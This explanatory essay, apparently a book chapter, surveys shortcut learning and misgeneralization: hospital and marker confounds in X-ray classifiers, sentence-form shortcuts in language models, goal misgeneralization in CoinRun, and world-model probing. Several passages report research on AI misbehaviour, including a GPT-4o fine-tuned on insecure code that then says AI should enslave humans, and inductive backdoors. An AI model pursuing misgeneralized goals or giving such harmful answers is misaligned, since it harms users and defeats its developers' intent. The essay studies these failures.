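The more strongly a film's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new films from the two training hospitals, and this rise is well outside the margin of error. Its scores on films from Indiana fell, but those figures are rough because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the balanced group runs from 0.645 to 0.819.

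### Why more films from the same hospitals do not help

A network can reduce its training loss by using the hospital a film came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for a given film are the odds at its hospital multiplied by a factor for what the lungs look like. With pneumonia rates of 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the other hospital, those hospital odds are 0.099 and 0.010. A network that minimizes its loss will therefore give identical lungs almost ten times the odds of pneumonia if the film comes from Mount Sinai.

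A million more films from the same two hospitals would let the network estimate this factor more precisely. Ranking by hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.71 in this group, which depends on the two rates, not on the number of films. A useless rule's lead over 50%, gained by chance, shrinks as cases accumulate, but the advantage from a shortcut does not. Zech and colleagues point out that the drop in Indiana is not ordinary overfitting, which would also have lowered the scores on new films from the training hospitals.

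Changing the composition of the data does help. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital gained the network nothing, and it did about as well in Indiana as at home. (Other methods train a model to ignore such differences between sources.)

Using films from only one hospital does not guarantee that a network will avoid learning false patterns. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish films from the inpatient wards and the emergency department without error. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the portable films from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

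They also describe a pattern that testing at new hospitals might not expose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled with this condition show the tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is more obvious than the collapse. It might also score well at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere insert these tubes. But like the blood-pressure drugs, the tube is a sign that a doctor has already found the problem, so in an emergency department the network would miss patients whom nobody had treated yet.

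### COVID-19 X-rays in 2020

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another. In a dataset built this way, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive films, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the NIH collection as negatives. They built a second dataset from Spanish collections, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films from the same region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

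In both cases, the networks scored an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out films from their own dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues report. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. The team had expected the Spanish data to be safer because its positive and negative films came from the same region, but the drop was similar.

The drop could also have occurred because the networks had learned a true sign of COVID-19 that was visible in films chosen for publication but absent from the films of many Spanish patients who had merely tested positive. That would have been a valid pattern applied too broadly. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it, but the gap remained. Simpler models showed the same gap.

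They then altered the films directly. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative film and left the lungs unchanged. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive film still got a high probability, but its odds fell by a factor of almost 300. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive films, also raised the predicted odds.

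The networks had probably also learned something about the disease, since maps of influential areas sometimes highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is partly an inference. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, a network can still recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, which will improve its score there if more men than women are infected at both hospitals. The team did not measure how much such patterns contributed.

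The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave said at the time that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent" (Allen School, 2021). According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised every hospital in a study to supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. They had found that changing the data mattered far more than changing the network's design.

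Later work supports this advice. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one artefact, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can tell a dataset's positive films from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither, though they could contain other shortcuts that nobody built a detector for.

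### Sentence forms that stand in for meaning

Text can carry the same kind of accidental mark as an X-ray. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues examined one such mark, the form of a sentence, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, such as verb, adverb, verb, noun. They worried that a language model might learn to associate a form with a subject area and answer from the form, with too little regard for what the words mean.

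To test this, they built a training set in which they controlled the association. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and used a different sentence form for each type of fact. The sentences were deliberately neutral, stating only that two things are related. A fact about a country, for instance, might read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The set had 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects. They used it to further train the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open language model that had already learned from about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

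They then asked for the same facts in different wording. Some questions kept the sentence form but replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same type. Others paraphrased the sentence in a new form, and others put facts into a form that belonged to another area. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions of the model trained to follow instructions.

| Model size | Own area's form | Another area's form | Own form with antonyms | Paraphrase of own form |
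|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when the sentence had another area's form. The largest model's score fell further, from 0.94 to 0.40. Larger models did better on paraphrases within an area, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.50 on a paraphrase of another area's form. Antonyms made almost no difference within an area, although they reverse the meaning of the sentence. Random words lowered the scores of all three models to 0.24 or less, so the models were not responding to the form alone.

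This is good evidence that a model of any of these sizes will learn such a shortcut if the training data contain it. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because each sentence stated only that two things are related, so its form was also the best clue to which fact the question was about. A person has both a birthplace and an occupation, and if a model gives one when the test expects the other, the ambiguity of the question may be the cause.

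Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real training collection, FlanV2, which pairs tasks with fixed templates. They classed a template as a model's own if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and they then tested the models with template words replaced by synonyms. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with its own templates and 0.48 with the others. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 0.69 to 0.36, and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. This evidence is weaker, partly because classing templates by whether the model had answered correctly would produce some of the gap even without a shortcut. The researchers could confirm that OLMo-2 had trained on this collection but not that the other models had, and they call the other models' results speculative. They tested no reasoning models.

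### Shortcuts in models tested in 2026

Newer models that accept images can also get good scores without using them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without mentioning that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Newer models have since replaced these four. The percentages include lucky guesses, and some questions legitimately contain part of the evidence, such as a patient's history.

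Another of their experiments shows how much a benchmark's wording can reveal about the answers. They trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions come from the same source as the training questions, so they share whatever regularities the small model had learned. This proves that the benchmark contains a shortcut, but not that a model given the X-ray relies on it.

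Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested more directly whether models rely on the image. They repeated each question with an X-ray from a different patient. The eight systems they tested had downloadable weights and were not the leading commercial models. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4 changed about as many of its correct answers when the new patient had the same diagnosis (13.6%) as when the diagnosis was the opposite (15.0%). Four systems responded to the diagnosis, but they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

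Some of those unchanged answers must come from misreading the new X-ray rather than from shortcuts in the questions. One of the four systems receives only the image, without the question's text, and it still kept about 40% of its answers.

Some recent work on reasoning uses "shortcut" in another sense, to mean a way of reaching an answer without a valid derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the science answers credited to frontier models came from guessing, numerical search or similar methods. This is a good reason to distrust the scores as a measure of reasoning, but a numerical search does not depend on how anyone collected the data.

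Other errors look like shortcuts but start from a true pattern. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven language models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away. Walking is sensible for most errands at that distance, but not for one that requires bringing the car.

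## How true patterns come to be applied where they fail

A pendulum is easier to study than the trip to the car wash because physics gives the right answer for every size of swing.

Suppose someone times a one-metre pendulum again and again but never pulls it more than 10 degrees from the vertical. The period, meaning the time for one swing out and back, is 2.01 seconds every time, and the person concludes that it doesn't depend on the size of the swing. Galileo noticed this about small swings in the early seventeenth century, and it made the pendulum useful for clocks. The true period is

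T = T₀(1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …), with T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

where θ is the largest angle from the vertical in radians, L the length and g the strength of gravity. At 10 degrees, the period is 0.2% longer than for a tiny swing. At 30 degrees it is 1.7% longer, at 60 degrees 7.3% and at 90 degrees 18%.

Ten swings to 10 degrees take 0.04 seconds longer than ten tiny swings, which is too little to notice with a handheld stopwatch. A clockmaker would notice the difference, because a clock adjusted for tiny swings would lose almost three minutes a day if its pendulum swung to 10 degrees.

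### Models too simple for the relation

The person with the stopwatch has in effect allowed only a single number as the answer for all swings. If the loss is the squared error, the best number is the average of the observed periods. For swings spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, that average is 2.01 seconds. For the same pendulum with swings spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, it is 2.12 seconds, which is 5.6% too long for the smallest swings and 10.5% too short for the largest.

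*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works out the same effect for straight lines. The true relation is y = x² plus random noise, and the slope of the best line is cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the best line is y = x − 1/6. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, the line is y = −x − 1/6, and over the whole range from −1 to 1 it is the flat line y = 1/3. Three analysts, each with unlimited data from one of these ranges, could therefore fit the best possible line and report that y rises with x, falls with x, and is unrelated to x, respectively. At x = −1, where y averages 1, the first analyst's line predicts −1.17.

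This is an input shift without a relation shift, since y depends on x in the same way throughout. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states that the slope of the best line depends on the mix of inputs if and only if the true relation is not a straight line. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that when research pools many studies and their slopes differ, the studies may have sampled different ranges of the same curve. A reader can easily check this when there is one input, but with several it can be practically impossible if the studies publish only separate summaries of each input.

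According to the same work, a model that is too simple is more likely to look right over a narrow range. Someone who never pulls the pendulum past 10 degrees will get a very good fit but learn almost nothing about larger swings. This is how the overly simple models that Manheim and Garrabrant describe can pass every check on the original cases.

A richer set of candidate functions would include the right curve, but a learner might still not find it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a language model can solve a problem step by step. In the usual method, the model can read everything it has written so far, while in the recursive method it sees only the current subtask. In theory, the two do about equally well on new problems from the same source as the training problems. On other problems, the usual method can fail because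 the model has learned to rely on text outside the current subtask. The model could have represented the correct rule, but a bias towards simple functions led training to a different one.

### Conditions that never varied

The person timing the pendulum could also change its length. They would find that the period is 2.006 × √L seconds, with L in metres. This holds for any length if the swings are small, but only where gravity is as strong as it was where they did the timing. Because gravity never changed during the timing, the rule has no separate term for it, and its effect is included in the number 2.006. On the Moon, the same pendulum would take about 2.5 times as long to swing. Gravity also varies enough on Earth to affect a clock. In the 1670s, the French astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock ran about two and a half minutes a day slower in Cayenne, near the equator, than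 in Paris.

Widening the set of candidate functions does not help here. If gravity is the same in every case, its variance is zero, so the formula for the slope would require dividing by zero. Taking more timings in the same place would not change that.

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all of the model's training data. About 220 of the roughly 940,000 examples teach Tülu 3, correctly, that Ai2 made it. But the finished model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' language models.

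Another 250 or so examples pair questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" with answers denying that he did. The premise is false in every one of these examples. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied fewer true inventions when the team removed false-premise questions or added questions in the same form with true premises. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so the changes preserved the behaviour the developers wanted.

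The link between the wording and a false premise is a shortcut by the tests set out earlier, because it came from how the developers chose the examples. The behaviour it triggers, correcting the premise, is right when the premise is false. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that training data of this kind show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify exactly when it should.

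The team found similar errors in commercial models, which have since been replaced. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Unlike with Tülu 3, the team could not trace this answer to particular training examples, so its cause is less certain.

### Using a prediction to make a decision

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One program produced readable rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

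In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a learned rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die, which they call "a true pattern in the training data". Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The rule was correct as a forecast of deaths under the hospitals' usual care, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

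The two uses need different probabilities. The records give P(death | asthma, usual care), but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs P(death | asthma, sent home). Suppose that 6% of asthma patients die under the usual intensive care and that 25% would die at home. A program trained on the records correctly predicts 6%, which is below the average of about 11% for all patients in the data. If the hospital sends asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk, a quarter of them die. The pattern holds for patients who receive the usual care, and patients sent home because of the prediction no longer receive it.

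A test on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients had also received the usual care. Correcting the asthma rule would probably slightly lower the measured accuracy.

On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team chose logistic regression for use with patients. Logistic regression had learned the same rule about asthma, but the researchers could change that rule's weight. They also knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining without the asthma patients. However, they worried that the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. One such rule could involve pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment.

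Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They fitted a model that adds together a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Anyone can inspect or redraw a curve, but this helps only if they know enough medicine to recognize a suspicious one. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, get care earlier and more aggressively, but they recommend investigating this before editing the curves.

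How far the asthma rule misleads depends on why those patients survived. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports the doctors' second explanation, which is that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and so probably seek help sooner. Patients sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but keep some of the benefit of seeking help early. The records cannot separate the two effects, and it would be unethical to send asthma patients home to measure how many would die.

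### Training cases that fit more than one rule

Sometimes the training cases fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, and the model learns the broader one. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level.

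The trained network played well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the character still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Throughout training, going right had earned the full reward, and so had going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which the network's skills carry over to new cases but the network uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

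The number of coins collected is a poor measure of the failure, because a character running to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later repetition in which the network, after training on 100,000 levels, collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come only from the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

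The training levels also fitted a third rule, "go to the wall at the end". To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But a second part of the system, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so the two parts had learned different rules from the same levels.

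In another game, the researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it followed.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this situation. Training is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both in every training condition. Training may then produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other conditions.

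A little variety can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. But a maze game needed much more variety. The network kept using location as a guide until its target could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

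It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because a character that ignores the coin still picks it up by accident in roughly half of the altered levels. Going right would therefore have lost it only about 1% of its total reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, can leave such a habit in place if the cases that would penalize it are rare enough. The proposed alternative is to minimize the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. A level with a misplaced coin then matters however rare it is. In experiments, this reduced the problem without always preventing it. It also requires developers to be able to generate cases that penalize the habit, which is harder for pneumonia than for a video game.

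### Narrow training of language models

Language models can apply what they learn from narrow training data much more broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained models on outdated bird names, and the models then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The training examples fitted both a narrow rule about birds and a broad rule about the period.

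In a related experiment that has had more follow-up, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, after the same training. Because the questions were selected and another AI model graded the answers, these percentages do not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

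The 6,000 examples fit "put flaws into code", but they also fit "harm the user". Betley and colleagues tested the second reading by keeping the insecure code but changing the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. Models trained on these examples did not show the broad misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that the misbehaviour depends on the intent the examples seem to show, and this comparison is good evidence for that because the code was the same in both cases.

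Betley and colleagues regard the effect as different from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful answers are scattered and serve no apparent goal. But neither the CoinRun network nor GPT-4o was trained on cases that showed where the learned behavior should stop. Mixing in other cases seems to help with language models too. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which the broad effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

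It is unclear whether a different way of training would have led to the narrow rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, and none clearly gave better behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. They could also predict how well a model would behave on the test questions after the narrow training from its activations on those questions beforehand. This suggests that the direction of the spread depends partly on what the model had already learned.

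In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested how predictable such side effects are. They took 24 traits, including cooperation and power-seeking, trained three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects in one model matched those in the other two fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted them less well from a description of the experiment, with a best correlation of about 0.35. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although human psychology would suggest the reverse. The team ran each combination only once, so individual results like this one are less certain than the overall correlations. For now, running the experiment on another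 model predicts the side effects better than reasoning about what the examples imply.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

People also learn from one set of cases and use what they learned to judge another. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) classify how the two sets can relate, using the example of a manager who hires people based on a test.

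| How the learning cases relate to the target cases | Example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from chance | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| They are only part of the target cases | Nobody sees how low scorers would perform, because they are never hired | Wicked |
| They include the target cases and more | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager does not know | Wicked |
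| They partly overlap | New employees get excellent mentors, who raise their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

A manager who has seen only high scorers is like someone who has seen only small swings. The mentors improve the outcomes of the people the manager selected, just as intensive care improves the outcomes of asthma patients. Judging by appearance relies on an incorrect pattern rather than an overextended one, because no relation existed in the first place.

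It is less clear that the pattern fails when high scorers stop applying. If the manager knows how people with each score perform, that knowledge still holds for the remaining candidates, but the manager misjudges how good the next group will be. The pattern becomes less accurate only if it was a rough approximation over the full range of scores, like a straight line fitted to a curve.

Hogarth and colleagues also retell a story about a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for feeling patients' tongues and predicting typhoid fever before other symptoms appeared. The predictions always came true because the physician's hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. Seeing more patients would only have made the physician more confident. A colleague who looked at the tongues without touching them could have discovered the mistake.

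Hogarth and colleagues argue that people usually assume the setting they learned in matches the one they are judging. The assumption takes little effort, and it often suffices because a judgement may only need to get the direction right. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. One remedy is to change the experience people learn from. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer had people watch a simulated random process produce outcomes one at a time. The participants then judged its probabilities quite accurately, on problems that people typically get wrong. But someone has to know the process well enough to simulate it, so a manager who does not know how low scorers would perform has to hire a few of them to find out.

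## Testing whether a model's internal representation matches the world

Besides collecting new cases, anyone who has a neural network's weights can look for its errors by comparing the numbers inside it with what it models. Researchers have done this mostly with games, street maps and simulators, where a program can supply the true state at every step. A state is whatever determines what can happen next, such as the arrangement of discs on a board. Nobody has a complete record of the state of a patient's lungs, so the same tests on an X-ray network would leave more link uncertainty, philosophers' term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject.

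### What a match would mean

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the true state of a living room and α(w) the image that the robot's camera makes of it. The early layers of a network, f₁, turn the image into a list of numbers, and the later layers turn that list into commands for the motors. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the room, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g such that

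g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least approximately. In other words, decoding the network's internal numbers gives the same position as looking at the room and marking the robot on the plan.

The function g has to be simple, usually a weighted sum. A complicated g could locate the robot from the image by itself, so the equation would hold for almost any network that preserves the image. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also want to exclude cases in which an equally simple function recovers φ(w) directly from the input or the output. For example, a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model can recover geographic facts. But counts of how often words occur together already contain a rough version of the same information, so this finding alone does not show that the model learned it.

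The definition is about how a network works, not how well it performs. A program that looks up each sequence of moves in a table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly without containing a model of the game.

The equation may also hold for only some states of the world, in which case the network has a local world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They make overextension possible because the network keeps computing outside the region where the equation holds, and it need not contain any signal that it has left that region. Suppose the vacuum cleaner learned its way around the ground floor and its owner carries it upstairs. The camera still produces an image, the decoded position is still a point on the ground-floor plan, and the motors still respond to it.

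The way many networks compute makes them likely to extend patterns beyond their training data. Freeborn describes how a network made of weighted sums, with negative results set to zero, divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a linear formula within each. Some of these regions extend indefinitely beyond the training cases, so the network keeps applying the formula it fitted at the edge of the data. Freeborn also argues that deep networks are often competent across many fragments, each reliable only locally. If so, each fragment may have its own boundary beyond which the network is unreliable.

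### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a small decoder trained to predict the true state from a finished network's internal representations. Researchers run the network on many cases, record its representations, fit the decoder on some of the cases, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probe is an attempt to find the function g.

The best-known example uses Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs and turn them over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as "E6", and not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, they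 chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then fitted probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A probe that computed only weighted sums was wrong on about 20% of squares, while one with an extra layer was wrong on 1.7%. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. But even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, and probes of such a network were wrong only about 26% of the time. The simpler probe therefore did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one.

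This result made the network's encoding of the board look complicated because the researchers had trained the probe to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that weighted sums work well if the probe classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The same network predicts moves for both players, so it has to distinguish the discs of whoever moves next from the opponent's. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. A failed probe can therefore mean only that the researchers chose different variables from the ones the network uses. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later recovered the board layout from seven language models, with accuracies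 of up to 99%.

A powerful probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a check called a control task, in which researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real task reflects its own capacity.

Even when a probe detects information that is really in the network, the network may not use it. Glocker and colleagues raised this objection about race in X-ray classifiers. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to choose among about 50 candidates. On the questions it got wrong, a probe of its last layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time.

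*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the corresponding parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. Someone using only probes to find where these parts affect the answer would therefore have chosen the wrong layer.

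### Changing the representation

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal representation by editing it. Partway through a computation, they change the network's internal numbers to encode an alternative state of the world, then let the network finish. If the output changes as it would in that alternative world, the network was using the representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

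Another method, amnesic probing, removes the information instead of replacing it. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the researchers who introduced it found that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the network relies on that property for its task.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested Othello-GPT by editing its internal numbers. They chose a square and adjusted the numbers, layer by layer, until the probe indicated a different disc there. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every missing or extra move as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it.

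They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the stronger result, because a network that had only associated sequences of moves with likely next moves would have no basis for predicting moves on these boards.

The result does not prove that Othello-GPT follows the rules in general. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that later investigations found it also uses various brittle heuristics. In 2024, some researchers suggested that even the board representation comes from a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each handle a small part of the board, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the edits show that the later layers use the board representation, while the heuristics concern how the earlier layers compute it.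 A representation computed from many small rules can be right in nearly every ordinary game but wrong in a position where one of the rules fails.

Edits can introduce error because they may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and because the result depends on the size of the edit. Failure is also hard to interpret, as later work on taxi routes showed.

### Comparing different routes to the same state

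Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a pair of measures. *Compression* checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. *Distinction* checks whether it accepts the right different ones after sequences that reach different states. (A later method, the inductive bias probe, examines what a model infers from small new datasets.)

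"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking whether each single move is legal is too easy a test. For example, in a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of states. Only a test that checks sequences of moves long enough to fill a column would reveal this.

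Their main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence listed a start and a destination, then one compass direction per intersection. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. They tested each model by having it give directions and sometimes replacing its chosen turn with another legal one to simulate a detour. The table shows the results.

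| Training routes | Next turn legal | Position read by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

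The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. It also did very well on the two older tests, which were the probe and whether its next turn was legal. But it did badly on compression and distinction, and it failed almost completely when 10% of its turns were replaced. The random-walk model was trained on far more varied trips and was much more robust, although only 74% of its routes were valid when 75% of its turns were replaced.

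Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions on 6,400 trips. Their algorithm used the real streets and added new ones only when a route couldn't be drawn without them. It still had to add streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate and drew the map again. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

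Networks trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly, even though the two had scored about equally on earlier tests.

### Tracing the wrong turns

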